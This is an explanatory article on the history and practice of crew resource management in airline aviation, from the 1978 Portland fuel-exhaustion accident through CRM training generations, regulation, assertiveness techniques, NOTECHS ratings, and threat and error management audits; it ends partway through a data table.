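In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-14* (1981), the NTSB also expressed concern that the Portland captain had had no guidance on the minimum fuel for beginning an approach. United was already adding such minimums to its flight manuals, and the Board wanted the rest of the industry to do the same. With a published minimum, a first officer can point out that the fuel has reached the limit instead of having to persuade the captain that it is low.

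Assertiveness was harder to establish through written procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Board returned to the subject after a 2009 crash in which a first officer had not pressed the captain about continuing a troubled approach. CRM training was already compulsory by then, and the Board asked the FAA to require role-playing or simulator exercises in which first officers practise voicing their concerns.

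## How did airlines come to train crews in teamwork?

The research behind the training is older than the Portland accident, and some of it is older than Tenerife. In 1972 the British psychologist Elwin Edwards classified what a pilot has to work with as "software" (such as manuals and procedures), "hardware", the environment, and "liveware" (people). KLM turned his research into a human-factors course in the late 1970s, according to Helmreich and colleagues. They give no exact year, so it is unclear whether KLM had planned the course before it lost its 747 at Tenerife in March 1977. NASA's *Airline Crew Training* also uses Edwards's vocabulary, sorting a crew's resources into "hardware, software and liveware".

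NASA's work began in 1973. Sams recounts that airline captains interviewed by NASA asked for non-technical training in leadership, command, communication and crew coordination. NASA also searched the confidential incident database and found 670 reports from jet transport flights that were relevant to how crews managed their resources. But filing these reports was voluntary, and researchers could not learn from them how a different crew would have handled the same problem. They could test that in a simulator by giving different crews the same problem.

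### One flight, many crews

For NASA, H. P. Ruffell Smith (1979) had about twenty three-person crews fly the same trip in a Boeing 747 simulator, and described the experiment in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions*. The first leg, from Washington to New York, was routine. On the second, towards London, an engine fault made the crew shut the engine down and decide where to land. Further failures, bad weather and a flight attendant who asked for help at awkward moments added to their work.

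Crews made more errors on average when the workload was higher, but the number varied greatly between crews. The increase was related to measures of the pilots' vigilance and to the number of days since their last flight, but not to the rise in their heart rates. Crews also differed in how long they took to make decisions and in the order they made them. Ruffell Smith thought these differences were related to how well the captain managed the resources on the flight deck.

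Robert Helmreich, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, examined where the errors occurred. He noted that in several cases the captain had taken over the flying while also trying to make the main decisions about the flight, and serious errors followed. In another case, the flight engineer was overloaded. In several crews, junior members tried to take over the captain's responsibilities.

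Helmreich concluded that the decision-maker is the last person a crew should overburden. The experiment provides only weak support for this, because some captains may have taken the controls when the flight was already going badly. A captain who gives the flying to someone else can also still become preoccupied, as McBroom did at Portland.

### The 1979 workshop

NASA presented its findings to the industry at a workshop in San Francisco from 26 to 28 June 1979. About seventy people attended, from 32 organisations in nine countries. The workshop took place six months after Portland and 27 months after Tenerife, though popular accounts sometimes say it came within weeks of Tenerife. By then the research programme was more than five years old.

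In one of two papers on the psychology of crews, Helmreich described two traits that he thought mattered in a captain. Goal orientation is the drive to get the task done, and group orientation covers warmth and sensitivity to other people's feelings. The "macho pilot" whom experts kept mentioning to him was high in goal orientation and low in group orientation. He expected such a pilot to do well alone in an emergency, but he thought a crew would do best under a captain who was high in both traits. This was a hypothesis, and he admitted that an authoritarian captain might also cope well in a crisis, when subordinates rely more on their leader.

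Lee Bolman, an organisational psychologist from Harvard, was more concerned with how a crew finds out that it is wrong. *Cockpit Resource Management*, a bibliography for the US Air Force (Povenmire, 1989), summarises his argument. Each pilot has a "theory of the situation", a picture of what is going on. In most accidents where crew management played a part, the pilot's picture was wrong and available information contradicted it. Bolman therefore wanted training to create two obligations. A crew member who suspects that anyone's picture is wrong must insist on testing it, and the person challenged must look for information that could settle the matter.

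At Tenerife, Schreuder's question partly met the first obligation, but his captain answered without checking and so did not meet the second. Assertiveness training for first officers and flight engineers would have addressed only Schreuder's part in that exchange.

Participants in the workshop thought that neither raising awareness nor writing new rules would be adequate without training. They did not produce a syllabus, but asked for more research and for NASA to coordinate work on what the training should contain. Many of the airlines still left committed to building courses. Until then, training in teamwork had been "almost unheard of", according to United training coordinator Cliff Lawson, whom NASA quotes.

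### Why pilots called it "charm school"

Helmreich and colleagues count United's 1981 course as the first comprehensive CRM programme in the United States and the model for what they call first-generation CRM training. United had hired consultants who trained corporate managers, and the course closely followed the consultants' existing product, the Managerial Grid of psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton.

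The grid scores managers from 1 to 9 on two scales, concern for production and concern for people. A manager who scores 9 for production and 1 for people drives the work forward and ignores the workers. One with the opposite scores keeps everybody content but lets the work slide. The ideal is 9 on both. These scales closely resemble Helmreich's two traits, but he was describing personality, which is hard to alter, while Blake and Mouton were describing a style that they thought managers could learn to change. United's pilots diagnosed their own styles in an intensive seminar and returned for further training every year.

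Other airlines' courses at the time also tried to correct individuals, especially authoritarian captains and timid junior crew members. The courses relied heavily on psychological tests and on games that had nothing to do with flying. In one popular game, "Lost on the Moon", players ranked supplies by their value for survival.

USAir had started even earlier, in 1979. *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, which Sellards presented at a later workshop, describes a programme of two or three days that included theories of personality, "left/right brain" studies, stress tests, sleep, diet, and marital and child-raising problems. Sellards believed that psychological tests, past incidents and colleagues' opinions could identify the pilots most likely to crash, and wrote of "neurotic" behaviour and of pilots who needed to talk things out.

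Some pilots understandably called such courses "charm school", or thought that the airline was trying to manipulate their personalities. The courses also had a practical weakness because they recommended general ways of dealing with people without defining good behaviour in a cockpit. A flight engineer could learn that he was not assertive enough and still not know that he should report the remaining fuel in minutes of flying time.

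The critics were a minority. At USAir, only 2 per cent of pilots thought beforehand that the training was unnecessary, and pilots rated it 4.75 out of 5 on average afterwards. The surveys were anonymous, so politeness is a less likely explanation, but they measured only whether pilots liked the course. Sellards also mentions pilots who said that the training had prevented two accidents, which nobody could check. Pilots also supported teamwork itself. In a survey at Air Canada in 1984 and 1985, which Sams cites, 96 per cent of those who replied agreed that effective crew concepts were essential, and pilots complained that airlines still concentrated on individual proficiency.

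There was also some reason to doubt that crews who got along better would fly better. Helmreich had studied aquanauts, divers who lived and worked in an undersea habitat, in the Tektite project. Povenmire reports that crews that performed better became more cohesive, but efforts to make crews more cohesive did not improve their performance. If the same is true of pilots, a seminar may make a crew friendlier without improving its flying.

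### From the captain's style to the crew's work

NASA and the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command held a second workshop in San Francisco from 6 to 8 May 1986. By then, enough airlines had courses that they could compare them. Orlady and Foushee (1987) collected the workshop papers in *Cockpit resource management training*. Working groups at the workshop predicted that CRM would eventually disappear as a separate subject because airlines would build it into all flight training and everyday operations.

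Delta's course is the usual example of the second generation, which was emerging around this time. Its designers, with NASA's help, moved the emphasis from the individual's style to how a crew works as a group. Pilots still attended an intensive seminar, but they now studied how to brief a crew, build a team, handle stress and keep track of the situation. Separate modules covered decision making and how to break a chain of errors before it ends in an accident.

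Teaching material from the same period dealt much more directly with flying. Povenmire reproduces a list that Schwartz drew up in 1986 of ten clues that a crew is losing track of its situation. They include fixation on one problem, an unresolved discrepancy, a missed target, and nobody flying the aircraft or looking out of the window. The crew of Eastern 401 had fixated on one problem, and the Portland crew had missed its own target for landing. A pilot can memorise such a list and use it in flight, which is hard to do with a score on a managerial grid.

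Pilots accepted these courses more readily, though not completely. Many courses still included games unrelated to aviation, and pilots complained of "psycho-babble" and were particularly annoyed by the word "synergy". Meanwhile, airlines were adopting the training largely without evidence that it worked. According to Sams, Helmreich and Wilhelm asked in 1987 whether research had shown that the training changed how crews coordinate, and they answered with an unequivocal no.

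### Cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics

In the early 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, maintenance staff, and dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Many airlines taught pilots and cabin crew in the same classroom. That might have helped at Portland. If the captain and the senior flight attendant had both learned to expect a deadline, either could have noticed that none had been set.

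The third generation of courses also covered more subjects. Some airlines taught crews how to work with cockpit automation, and some ran leadership courses for new captains. Instructors and check airmen, the senior pilots who examine other pilots, received special training in recognising and reinforcing good teamwork. Courses also began to cover how the airline itself, including its culture, influences what crews do. The FAA encouraged airlines to take part, and in the early 1990s it sponsored an introductory handbook on how to develop, run and evaluate a programme. In the handbook's summary, the FAA was already more confident than Helmreich and Wilhelm had been, citing recent findings that CRM training could significantly improve crew performance.

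Helmreich and colleagues supported joint training but thought that a course for pilots, flight attendants and mechanics could not cover any one job in depth and might be too general to change how any of them worked. They also suspected that the courses had lost some of their original focus on reducing human error as the audience grew.

### Into the simulator

Airlines also taught teamwork through line-oriented flight training (LOFT), which they had first developed for a different reason. Ordinary simulator sessions were one malfunction after another, repeated and out of context. In LOFT, a full crew flies an entire trip in real time, with the paperwork, radio calls and quiet stretches of a normal flight, and has to deal with whatever goes wrong until landing. Some of the earliest CRM programmes included LOFT because it let crews practise what they had heard in the seminar.

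The instructor introduced problems that no pilot could solve alone and did not interfere while a video camera recorded the crew. Afterwards the instructor picked out important moments on the tape and let the crew judge its own teamwork, leaving technical performance for a separate part of the discussion. United's Lawson thought this was among the most valuable parts of the training, since a pilot could see how his manner affected the others. The instructor then erased the tape, with some ceremony, so that nobody had to fear it would be used elsewhere.

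Sellards was not convinced that crews needed to train in the simulator. He thought a pilot who could not apply a classroom lesson in the cockpit was potentially dangerous anyway. But knowing that one should challenge a captain is different from doing it while the captain is busy and sure of himself. Sellards also thought structured exercises might teach pilots to expect structure in real emergencies, which have none. That objection has some force against a session in which everyone knows the engine is about to fail, but less against a full simulated flight whose problems the crew cannot predict. The FAA favored using the simulator.

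In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary programme that lets airlines design their own training instead of following the standard rules. In exchange, an airline must give all its flight crews both CRM and line-oriented flight training (LOFT), and build CRM into technical training. To do so, the airline analyses what pilots need to learn for each type of aircraft and identifies the teamwork involved in each part. For example, crews training for an engine failure practise dividing the work as well as controlling the aircraft. Most of the major US airlines were moving to the programme by the late 1990s, and Helmreich and colleagues call this integration the fourth generation of CRM.

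Some airlines went further and wrote teamwork into their checklists, requiring crews to take specific steps, especially when something unusual had happened. This addressed the old complaint that nobody had defined good behaviour. Like a published fuel minimum, it also made a first officer's warning depend less on the captain's temperament.

The programme also brought in formal evaluation. In a line operational evaluation, an examiner grades the crew on a complete simulated flight. Foushee and Helmreich had warned in the 1980s that training and examining should stay strictly separate if the training ever became compulsory. Erasing the tapes had also been meant to keep the two apart. Helmreich and colleagues accepted that crews could coordinate well in the simulator, when their qualifications were at stake, and then not do so on ordinary flights.

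Airlines generally agreed that the new programme improved training, although in 1999 there were no data yet to confirm it. Helmreich and colleagues worried more that crews did not understand the purpose of CRM. When interviewers asked pilots what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better," which did not mention error, the reason for working together. Helmreich's group proposed a fifth generation of CRM that focused on error again, and a sixth added the outside threats that crews face.

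### Did the training really change in generations?

Pollitt and colleagues doubt that CRM developed in distinct generations. They think it changed slowly and piecemeal. They are captains, CRM trainers and human-factors researchers, and they chose their literature by judgement instead of by a systematic search, so their view is more an informed opinion than a measurement.

The details in Helmreich and colleagues' own account mostly support them. LOFT and yearly refresher training sound like later refinements, but some first-generation programmes already included them. Games unrelated to flying continued into the second generation, and airlines were still running second-generation courses in 1999. USAir described its personality tests at the same workshop where others were looking ahead to a time when CRM would be absorbed into ordinary training. The US armed forces settled on seven skills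 in the 1990s and had barely changed their model since, according to a 2019 assessment cited by Pollitt and colleagues. The generations are a fair guide to what the leading airlines were trying at a given time, but a poor one to what a particular pilot was taught.

Some of the training has also regressed. Pollitt and colleagues describe airlines that now deliver CRM as passive lectures or as e-learning that a pilot completes alone, even though the course is meant to teach teamwork. Forrest, a critic they cite, regrets the loss of "intensive introspection done publicly in a seminar style format". The format Forrest describes resembles the courses that pilots once mocked as charm school.

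### When the training became compulsory

For most of this history, airlines did not have to offer the training. Sellards complained in 1986 that nobody had mandated it, and Sams, writing a little later, wrote of an American requirement as a future possibility.

The FAA issued that requirement in December 1995. Since March 1998, section 121.404 of the Federal Aviation Regulations has barred airlines from using pilots or flight engineers who have not completed approved initial CRM training. The rule took effect for pilots nearly nineteen years after the NTSB's Portland recommendation. It has applied to flight attendants and dispatchers since March 1999, but it does not cover mechanics. Airlines must also give recurrent training, and a LOFT session can count towards it for flight crew.

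Smaller commuter and charter operators had until March 2013 to train their crews in crew resource management. Their rule, section 135.330, requires courses to cover the captain's authority, communication, building and maintaining a team, workload, situation awareness, fatigue, stress, and decision making.

In Europe, the requirement came through JAR-OPS 1, a common code that national aviation authorities began to apply to airlines in 1998. It became directly binding European Union law in 2008. Under the current EU regulation, number 965/2012, pilots must have CRM training suited to their role before they fly for an airline. CRM is also part of their training on a new type of aircraft, their recurrent training, and the course for new captains. Cabin crew have similar requirements. In 2015, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a major update to the training, adding resilience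 and how to manage startle and surprise in the first moments after something unexpected happens.

Pollitt and colleagues find the European syllabus broad but shallow, because the authorities list many topics but give little guidance on what to teach under each. An airline with enough staff and money can use that freedom to fit the course to its own pilots and routes. A small airline may hire an outside trainer, whom the regulator does not directly oversee, so the airline must judge whether the course is good.

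## What does a trained crew do differently?

CRM mostly adds set forms of talk to a flight, which pilots practise until they come easily. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) describes many of these forms in its *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2023), which trainers know as CAP 737. Pollitt and colleagues call the handbook probably the key publication for people who teach and assess CRM. Airlines set their own wording, so pilots at different companies learn different phrases for the same job.

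### Briefing and dividing the work

Before takeoff and before the approach, the pilots talk through what they are about to do and what might go wrong. A captain can use this briefing to invite correction in advance: "If you see something you don't like, tell me, even if you're not sure." Otherwise the first officer has to work out during the approach whether a challenge would be welcome.

A captain can also defer too much. The CAA describes a first officer who damaged an aircraft while landing in a gusty crosswind at the limit. Both pilots had wished the captain were flying, but neither said so. The CAA suspects that CRM training may have contributed by making the captain feel he should not take away the first officer's landing. The captain could have settled this in a briefing by saying, "It's your landing, but if the gusts pass 30 knots, I'll take it."

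When something breaks, the captain divides the work by saying, "You fly and talk to air traffic control. I'll run the checklist." The first officer replies, "I have control." This helps keep the whole crew from becoming absorbed in the fault, as happened on Eastern 401. It also means the captain doesn't have to fly the aircraft while deciding what to do. The captain must also name someone to track the time and the fuel.

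### Closing the loop

In closed-loop communication, the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it. For example, the pilot flying says "Flaps fifteen," the pilot monitoring repeats "Flaps fifteen" and moves the lever, and the pilot flying checks that the reply matches the order. This catches words that someone missed or misheard. It also guards against inattention, since a busy pilot may hear a message, and even react to it, without taking in its meaning.

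Repeating the words does not guarantee that both pilots understand them the same way. In a simulator, a checklist line told one crew to turn off the battery switch on the "emergency gangbar", a bar on the switch panel. The pilot monitoring paused in the wrong place and read it as "Bat switch on, Emergency Gangbar off". The pilot flying asked whether he was sure. The pilot monitoring read it again with the same pause, the pilot flying did as he said, and the aircraft lost all electrical power. Asking which switch to move, and which way, would have tested whether they understood the instruction the same way.

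### Raising a concern

With graded assertiveness, a subordinate can start gently and become more direct. In the CAA's examples, an aircraft is too high on its approach and needs the speed brake, a set of wing panels that help it slow down and descend.

| Step | Words in the handbook | What the captain has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "Looks like a bit of a tail wind" | Work out the problem |
| Question | "Looks like we are getting high - what's the plan?" | State a plan |
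| Assertion | "We're not within the ATC height restriction, we need speed brake immediately" | Take a named action |
| Emergency phrase | "Captain you must listen…" | Stop and attend |

The CAA prefers the gentle steps when there is time, because a blunt challenge can harm relations in the cockpit for the rest of the flight. A question also lets the captain correct the mistake without feeling caught out. When the problem is urgent, the subordinate should go straight to a specific, impersonal assertion, preferably one that includes a solution. The emergency phrase is for exceptional situations, and only some airlines have one.

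*Graded Assertiveness Training Models*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, mentions two other ladders, Besco's PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) and the shorter CUS ("I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue").

Some warnings need no tact because the procedure specifies the wording. If the speed goes outside a set limit, the pilot monitoring calls "Speed" and the pilot flying must answer "Correcting" and correct it. Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot monitoring who gets no adequate response to two such calls assumes that the pilot flying is incapacitated and takes over with "I have control" or, in America, "My aircraft".

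The rule addresses a problem found in simulator trials that the Staines inquiry cited, in which some copilots let a subtly incapacitated captain fly into the ground. It also lets the first officer act without having to diagnose the captain. Pilots still find it hard to use. *My Aircraft!*, a safety article from the aviation insurer Global Aerospace, says they consider taking the controls almost rude, and urges them to do it at once if the other pilot is not correcting a deviation.

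A first officer's account in the CAA handbook shows what that can lead to. The captain had levelled off and added power with the speed brake still out. The first officer called "speed brake up" twice, got no answer, and reached across to close it, as the airline's procedure required. The captain slapped the hand away, closed it himself and told the first officer off. After that, the two exchanged only standard calls. Following the procedure had led to the error being corrected, but the first officer thought the atmosphere would have been dangerous in an emergency.

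### Deciding, setting limits and looking back

Many airlines teach crews a decision method for problems that have no ready-made procedure. In FORDEC, the crew works through the facts, the options, the risks and benefits of each, the decision, its execution and a check on the result. DODAR stands for diagnose, options, decide, assign and review. With either method, a captain might start by asking "What do we know?" and end by asking "Is this still working?" Both are meant to stop a crew from settling on the first answer and never reviewing it.

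Some airlines add a T for time at the front, making it T-DODAR. The crew first asks how long they have, because in some emergencies five minutes of careful discussion is the worst choice.

The evidence for these methods is mixed. According to the CAA, studies by Li and Harris found that pilots who used them assessed situations and managed risks better, but more slowly. Jarvis, who edited the handbook, found no strong evidence that they improved the decisions of private and other general aviation pilots heading into unexpected bad weather. Crews using a method can also still lack a fact they need. In a classroom exercise that the CAA suggests, crews have five minutes to choose between three airports for a night diversion. The one that looks best has no runway lights, which the instructor mentions only if somebody asks. Crews are likely to miss this if they begin by comparing the airports,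 and more likely to ask if they begin by listing what a night landing needs.

A trained crew agrees on a limit in advance, in case it later becomes too absorbed in a problem to decide well. A captain might say, "If we haven't fixed it by twenty to six, we land with what we've got."

After the flight, the captain can use a debriefing to address problems the crew was too busy to discuss in the air. The captain might say, "I missed your first call about the speed. What would have got through to me?" The CAA advises captains to acknowledge a challenge even when they reject it, and to show afterwards that they valued it. Otherwise, a junior pilot may learn from a curt reply to keep quiet next time.

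### The Portland hold, replayed

The United crew that ran out of fuel at Portland in 1978 had none of this training. The transcript in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) and the FAA's fuel timeline show where each technique might have helped.

When the hold began at 17:12, McBroom could have worked on the landing gear himself, left Beebe to fly and use the radio, and told Mendenhall to report every five minutes how many minutes of fuel were left. He could also have told the crew that they would start the approach at 17:45, whatever the lights showed. At 17:45 the aircraft would still have had 28 minutes of fuel.

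At 17:44, McBroom agreed with the airline's staff in San Francisco to land at about 18:05. Asking "How long have we got?" would have shown that the tanks would be empty eight minutes after the planned landing. The dispatcher told investigators that he had expected the fuel to be low on landing, but sufficient. The first warning on the cockpit recording that fuel would be low came from Mendenhall at 17:50.

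Between 17:46 and 17:49, the crew checked the fuel twice. Beebe asked Mendenhall how much was left, heard "Five thousand" and said "Okay". Two minutes later McBroom told Beebe "Five", and Beebe repeated it. Both exchanges were good closed-loop communication and the number was correct, but neither showed how little time was left, because nobody converted the fuel into minutes by saying, for example, "Five thousand, that's 23 minutes".

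At 17:50, Beebe questioned the extra quarter of an hour by asking "Fifteen minutes?" A question is the second step on the CAA's ladder. Mendenhall's "Not enough" was more direct, but it didn't give a time or an action. A full assertion would have been "That leaves us less than eight minutes of fuel. We need to start the approach now."

At 17:57, McBroom sent Mendenhall, the flight engineer, to the cabin. Beebe had just heard that 4,000 lb of fuel remained, enough for about 18 minutes, and could have said so before Mendenhall left. McBroom told Mendenhall that he would like to land in about ten minutes, but he was thinking of the cabin, not the fuel. The first engine was failing ten minutes later.

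The two-challenge rule fits the 18:01 turn away from the airport badly, because it lets a pilot monitoring take the controls and Beebe was already flying. He would have had to refuse the controller's heading instead, by saying "Unable. We need to turn towards the airport now." A minute later Mendenhall reported "about three on the fuel", and McBroom said "Okay" and went on to the fuel pumps. If there had been a published fuel minimum, with a call such as "Minimum fuel" and a required response such as "Starting the approach", "Okay" would plainly have been the wrong answer.

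The fuel remarks stand out in a replay like this one because we know the aircraft ran out of fuel. On the recording, they are scattered among talk of brace positions, emergency exits, brakes and the gear warning horn, all of which concerned the danger the crew expected. If the gear had collapsed on landing and passengers had died in a half-prepared cabin, investigators might have searched the same conversation for someone who should have asked for more time to prepare.

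We also cannot know how McBroom would have answered. He had accurate figures and a warning from his flight engineer, and they did not change his plan. Beebe or Mendenhall would have had to see the danger before making the assertions, and Mendenhall may not have seen it. The case for the deadline and the assigned fuel watch is stronger, because the crew could have set up both at 17:12, before anyone had to recognise which warning mattered. Every hold uses fuel, so deciding to set a fuel limit does not require hindsight.

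### How examiners rate these skills

Teamwork is harder to grade than whether a pilot held the right altitude. Examiners grade it with behavioural markers, short descriptions of observable actions or speech that indicate good or poor skill. In the late 1990s, European aviation authorities wanted a method that any airline could use. *Development of the NOTECHS (non-technical skills) system for assessing pilots’ CRM skills* (Flin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting system, which researchers from four countries designed to rate each pilot separately instead of the crew as a whole.

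NOTECHS has four categories: cooperation, leadership and managerial skills, situation awareness, and decision making. Communication has no category of its own because it is part of all four, and it is also how an examiner finds out what pilots are thinking. Flin and colleagues quote a definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

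| Element | Example of good practice | Example of poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems, including fuel | Monitors and reports changes | Does not ask for updates |
| External environment | Collects information on position, weather and traffic | Does not enquire about changes |
| Time | Discusses time constraints with the crew | Sets no priorities regarding time limits |

If a captain repeated McBroom's hold in a simulator, an examiner would rate him reasonably well on systems, because he read out the fuel correctly, but badly on time. He let his landing time slip without discussing how long the fuel would last, and he was surprised when an engine failed. The scale runs from "very good" to "very poor", and his grade for time would likely be "very poor", which the version in the CAA handbook reserves for behaviour that directly endangers the flight.

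*NOTECHS* (van Avermaete, 1998) sets out rules for licence examinations under which one unacceptable element makes the whole category unacceptable. The examiner must then name the element, describe the behaviour in standard terms, and explain how it threatened safety. Examiners may not judge personality, so "did not relate fuel to time" is allowed but "stubborn" is not. The behaviour must normally form a pattern. Van Avermaete points out that few examiners would fail a candidate for being 120 feet too high at one moment in an otherwise perfect flight.

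A pilot can fail for poor teamwork only if it has a technical consequence that endangers the flight or could endanger it, such as running out of fuel. A pilot whose poor teamwork has no such consequence would pass, with a note recommending more training. Van Avermaete feared that without this rule, examiners would stop reporting poor teamwork because any report could end in a failed examination.

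To test the system, 105 instructors from 14 airlines rated pilots acting out eight scenarios on video. Flin and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the instructors were consistent, and that ratings differed from an expert panel's by less than one point on average. That is respectable after half a day's training, though one point can separate "acceptable" from "poor". The researchers recommended at least two days of training for instructors who would use the system in practice.

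The UK CAA's guidance, *GM6 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, still includes the NOTECHS categories and lets each airline choose its rating scale. But the 2023 handbook treats NOTECHS as an older system and is built around nine competencies from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, which cover flying skills and teamwork in one framework. The examiner still works from a list of observable behaviours, such as escalating a concern appropriately until the crew resolves it.

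The CAA warns that hardly anyone has tested whether ratings on such lists reflect how well pilots perform. Agreement between examiners does not show that the ratings are accurate, because examiners can apply the same list consistently and still miss what matters. For instance, they cannot mark a pilot for noticing that the fuel is low if the pilot does so silently.

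## What is threat and error management, and what do observers see on ordinary flights?

By the late 1990s, pilots could say that CRM helped them work together, but they often left out why that mattered. Helmreich and colleagues also found that pilots surveyed several years after their first course supported CRM's basic ideas less than before, even at airlines that gave refresher training. Every airline had a few pilots who had rejected the training from the start, and remedial courses did little to change them.

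Helmreich's group wanted a justification for the training that would be hard to dispute, even for pilots who dismissed leadership seminars as charm school. They drew on the work of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, and started from the premise that even skilled people will always make errors and that an organisation can learn from them. The sceptical pilots knew from experience that they made errors, such as dialling in the wrong altitude.

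Many pilots nevertheless overrated themselves. In the group's surveys, most believed that a true professional leaves personal problems behind when flying and makes decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal day. The group therefore wanted the recast courses, the fifth generation of CRM, to start with the limits of human performance, including fatigue and overload. The courses would then present familiar techniques, such as briefings and cross-checks, as three lines of defence: avoiding errors, trapping errors before they take effect, and mitigating the harm from those that get through.

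Continental Airlines rebuilt its CRM course around error management and put all its pilots through it. The airline also taught its instructors to see a well-managed error as a sign of an effective crew.

The sixth generation, from the early 2000s, added the outside problems that crews face. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, compare the result, threat and error management (TEM), to defensive driving. The model has three main terms:

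- A threat is an event, or somebody else's error, that arises outside the crew's influence, makes the flight more complex, and needs the crew's attention if the flight is to stay safe.
- An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended, reduces the safety margin and makes trouble more likely.
- An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from the crew's actions or inaction and clearly reduces the safety margin.

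A controller's mistaken instruction is therefore a threat, while a pilot's mistake in following a correct instruction is an error. At Portland in 1978, the landing gear fault was a threat, losing track of the fuel was an error, and the low fuel that followed was an undesired aircraft state.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, now requires airlines to teach TEM to crews who fly internationally.

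### One wrong waypoint, from threat to recovery

A modern airliner's autopilot can follow a route that the pilots type into a flight management computer as a series of waypoints, or named positions. Helmreich and colleagues illustrate the three defences with a crew that enters a wrong waypoint and flies a working aircraft into the ground. The example below applies the whole model to that event, using hypothetical details.

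Suppose a controller changes the arrival route late in a descent over mountains. The change and the mountains are both threats. The crew can manage them by reviewing where the high ground is or by asking the controller for more time. If they do, the first officer may enter the new route without error.

Suppose instead that the first officer hurries and makes an error, selecting a waypoint with a similar name on the wrong side of a ridge. The captain can trap the error by comparing the entry with the chart before the first officer activates it. If the captain is busy and approves the entry without looking, the aircraft turns towards the ridge and is in an undesired state.

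The crew can still mitigate the error. One pilot notices that the aircraft's heading does not match the chart. The crew can then search the computer for the mistake, or disconnect the autopilot, climb and turn away. Merritt and Klinect advise crews to recover first and look for the cause later. In their own example, a crew programs the computer for the approach to runway 26R instead of 26L and misses the mistake when checking. Once the aircraft is heading for the wrong runway, flying by hand to the right one is quicker than correcting the computer.

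A poor response to an error can also lead to another error. For example, if both pilots are bent over the computer fixing the route, they may let the aircraft descend below its assigned altitude. Comparing the aircraft's position with the plan helps at every stage, and the earlier the crew does it, the less they have to correct.

### How an audit works

Threat and error management (TEM) grew out of a 1994 project at Delta Air Lines, which wanted to know whether pilots used its new CRM training on ordinary flights. Simulator sessions could not show this. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) points out that pilots in a simulator fly "by the book" because they have no schedule to keep. Delta and researchers at the University of Texas therefore put observers on more than 450 regular flights. At first the observers rated only teamwork. The researchers later had them record errors,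 and then threats, because a list of errors was incomplete without the conditions in which crews had made them.

Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) describe the resulting method, the line operations safety audit (LOSA), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*. Before any observations, the airline's managers and the pilots' union sign an agreement that the data will be anonymous and that nobody will use them to discipline a pilot. Every pilot receives a copy. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that runs audits for airlines, refuses to work without such an agreement.

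Managers and the union then each list possible observers, and the airline invites people who appear on both lists. Most are the airline's own line pilots, usually joined by two or three retired pilots from outside. Their training lasts about five days and includes trial observations and a session to compare how they recorded them.

Before the flight, the observer asks the crew for permission to ride in the jump seat, a spare cockpit seat. If the crew refuses, the observer finds another flight without asking questions. Frequent refusals suggest that pilots distrust the audit, in which case Klinect and colleagues would suspend it. During the flight, the observer stays unobtrusive but speaks up if the crew has missed a danger.

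The observer does not write down names, dates or flight numbers. After the flight, the observer writes an account of each phase, often taking three or four hours, and codes every threat and error. For each error, the observer codes its type, who made it, who noticed it, how the crew responded and the outcome. The observer also rates the crew's teamwork.

Analysts check the codes against the written accounts. A panel from the airline then compares the data with the airline's manuals and removes incorrect entries. For instance, if an observer has recorded a missing callout as an error but the airline's procedures do not require that callout, the panel deletes the entry. The airline uses the results to choose what to fix, reports back to its pilots, and can repeat the audit two or three years later.

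The promise of no penalty is meant to keep the data accurate, because pilots who feared for their jobs would be on their best behaviour, as in an examination. As of 2003, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over anything observers saw in more than 2,200 audited flights. But observers also record deliberate rule-breaking. In *L.O.S.A.N.G.E.*, a study for the French civil aviation authority, Joseph and Moulin (2005) thought that pilots who broke rules on purpose were less clearly protected.

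### What the observers recorded

Merritt and Klinect report results from 4,532 flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006.

| | Total recorded | Average per flight | Flights with at least one | Share mismanaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threats | 19,053 | 4.2 | 97% | 10% |
| Errors | 13,675 | 3.0 | about 80% | 25% |
| Undesired aircraft states | 2,589 | 0.6 | about 35% | not reported |

A threat is mismanaged if it leads to a crew error, and an error is mismanaged if it leads to another error or an undesired aircraft state. Bad weather and air traffic control each accounted for about a quarter of the threats. Crews had the most trouble with air traffic control, especially late changes and clearances that were hard to comply with.

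The share of errors that crews "managed" makes them look more watchful than they were. Crews did not notice, or did not respond to, about 45 per cent of their errors, but only 25 per cent of all errors led to anything worse. At least a fifth of all errors therefore led to nothing worse even though nobody corrected them. Ignoring some of these may have been good judgement. Joseph and Moulin note that a busy pilot may sensibly ignore a harmless slip to save attention for something else.

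Procedural errors, such as missing a checklist item, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Errors in handling the aircraft or its automation made up a third of all errors but three-quarters of the mismanaged ones.

The figures also support adding threats to the model. About 30 per cent of undesired states began with a mismanaged threat. If each mismanaged threat led to one error, those errors made up only about 14 per cent of all errors, so they were more likely than other errors to put the aircraft in an undesired state.

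About 5 per cent of flights had an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it should be in a steady descent to the runway. Crews broke off only 5 per cent of these approaches. In a sample of this size, that means crews broke off about 11 of roughly 225 unstable approaches.

Averages like these hide large differences between airlines. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, compared three airlines and warned against treating the data as norms for the industry. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

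| Airline | Threats per flight | Errors per flight | Errors with consequences | Consequential errors per flight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3.3 | 0.86 | 18% | 0.15 |
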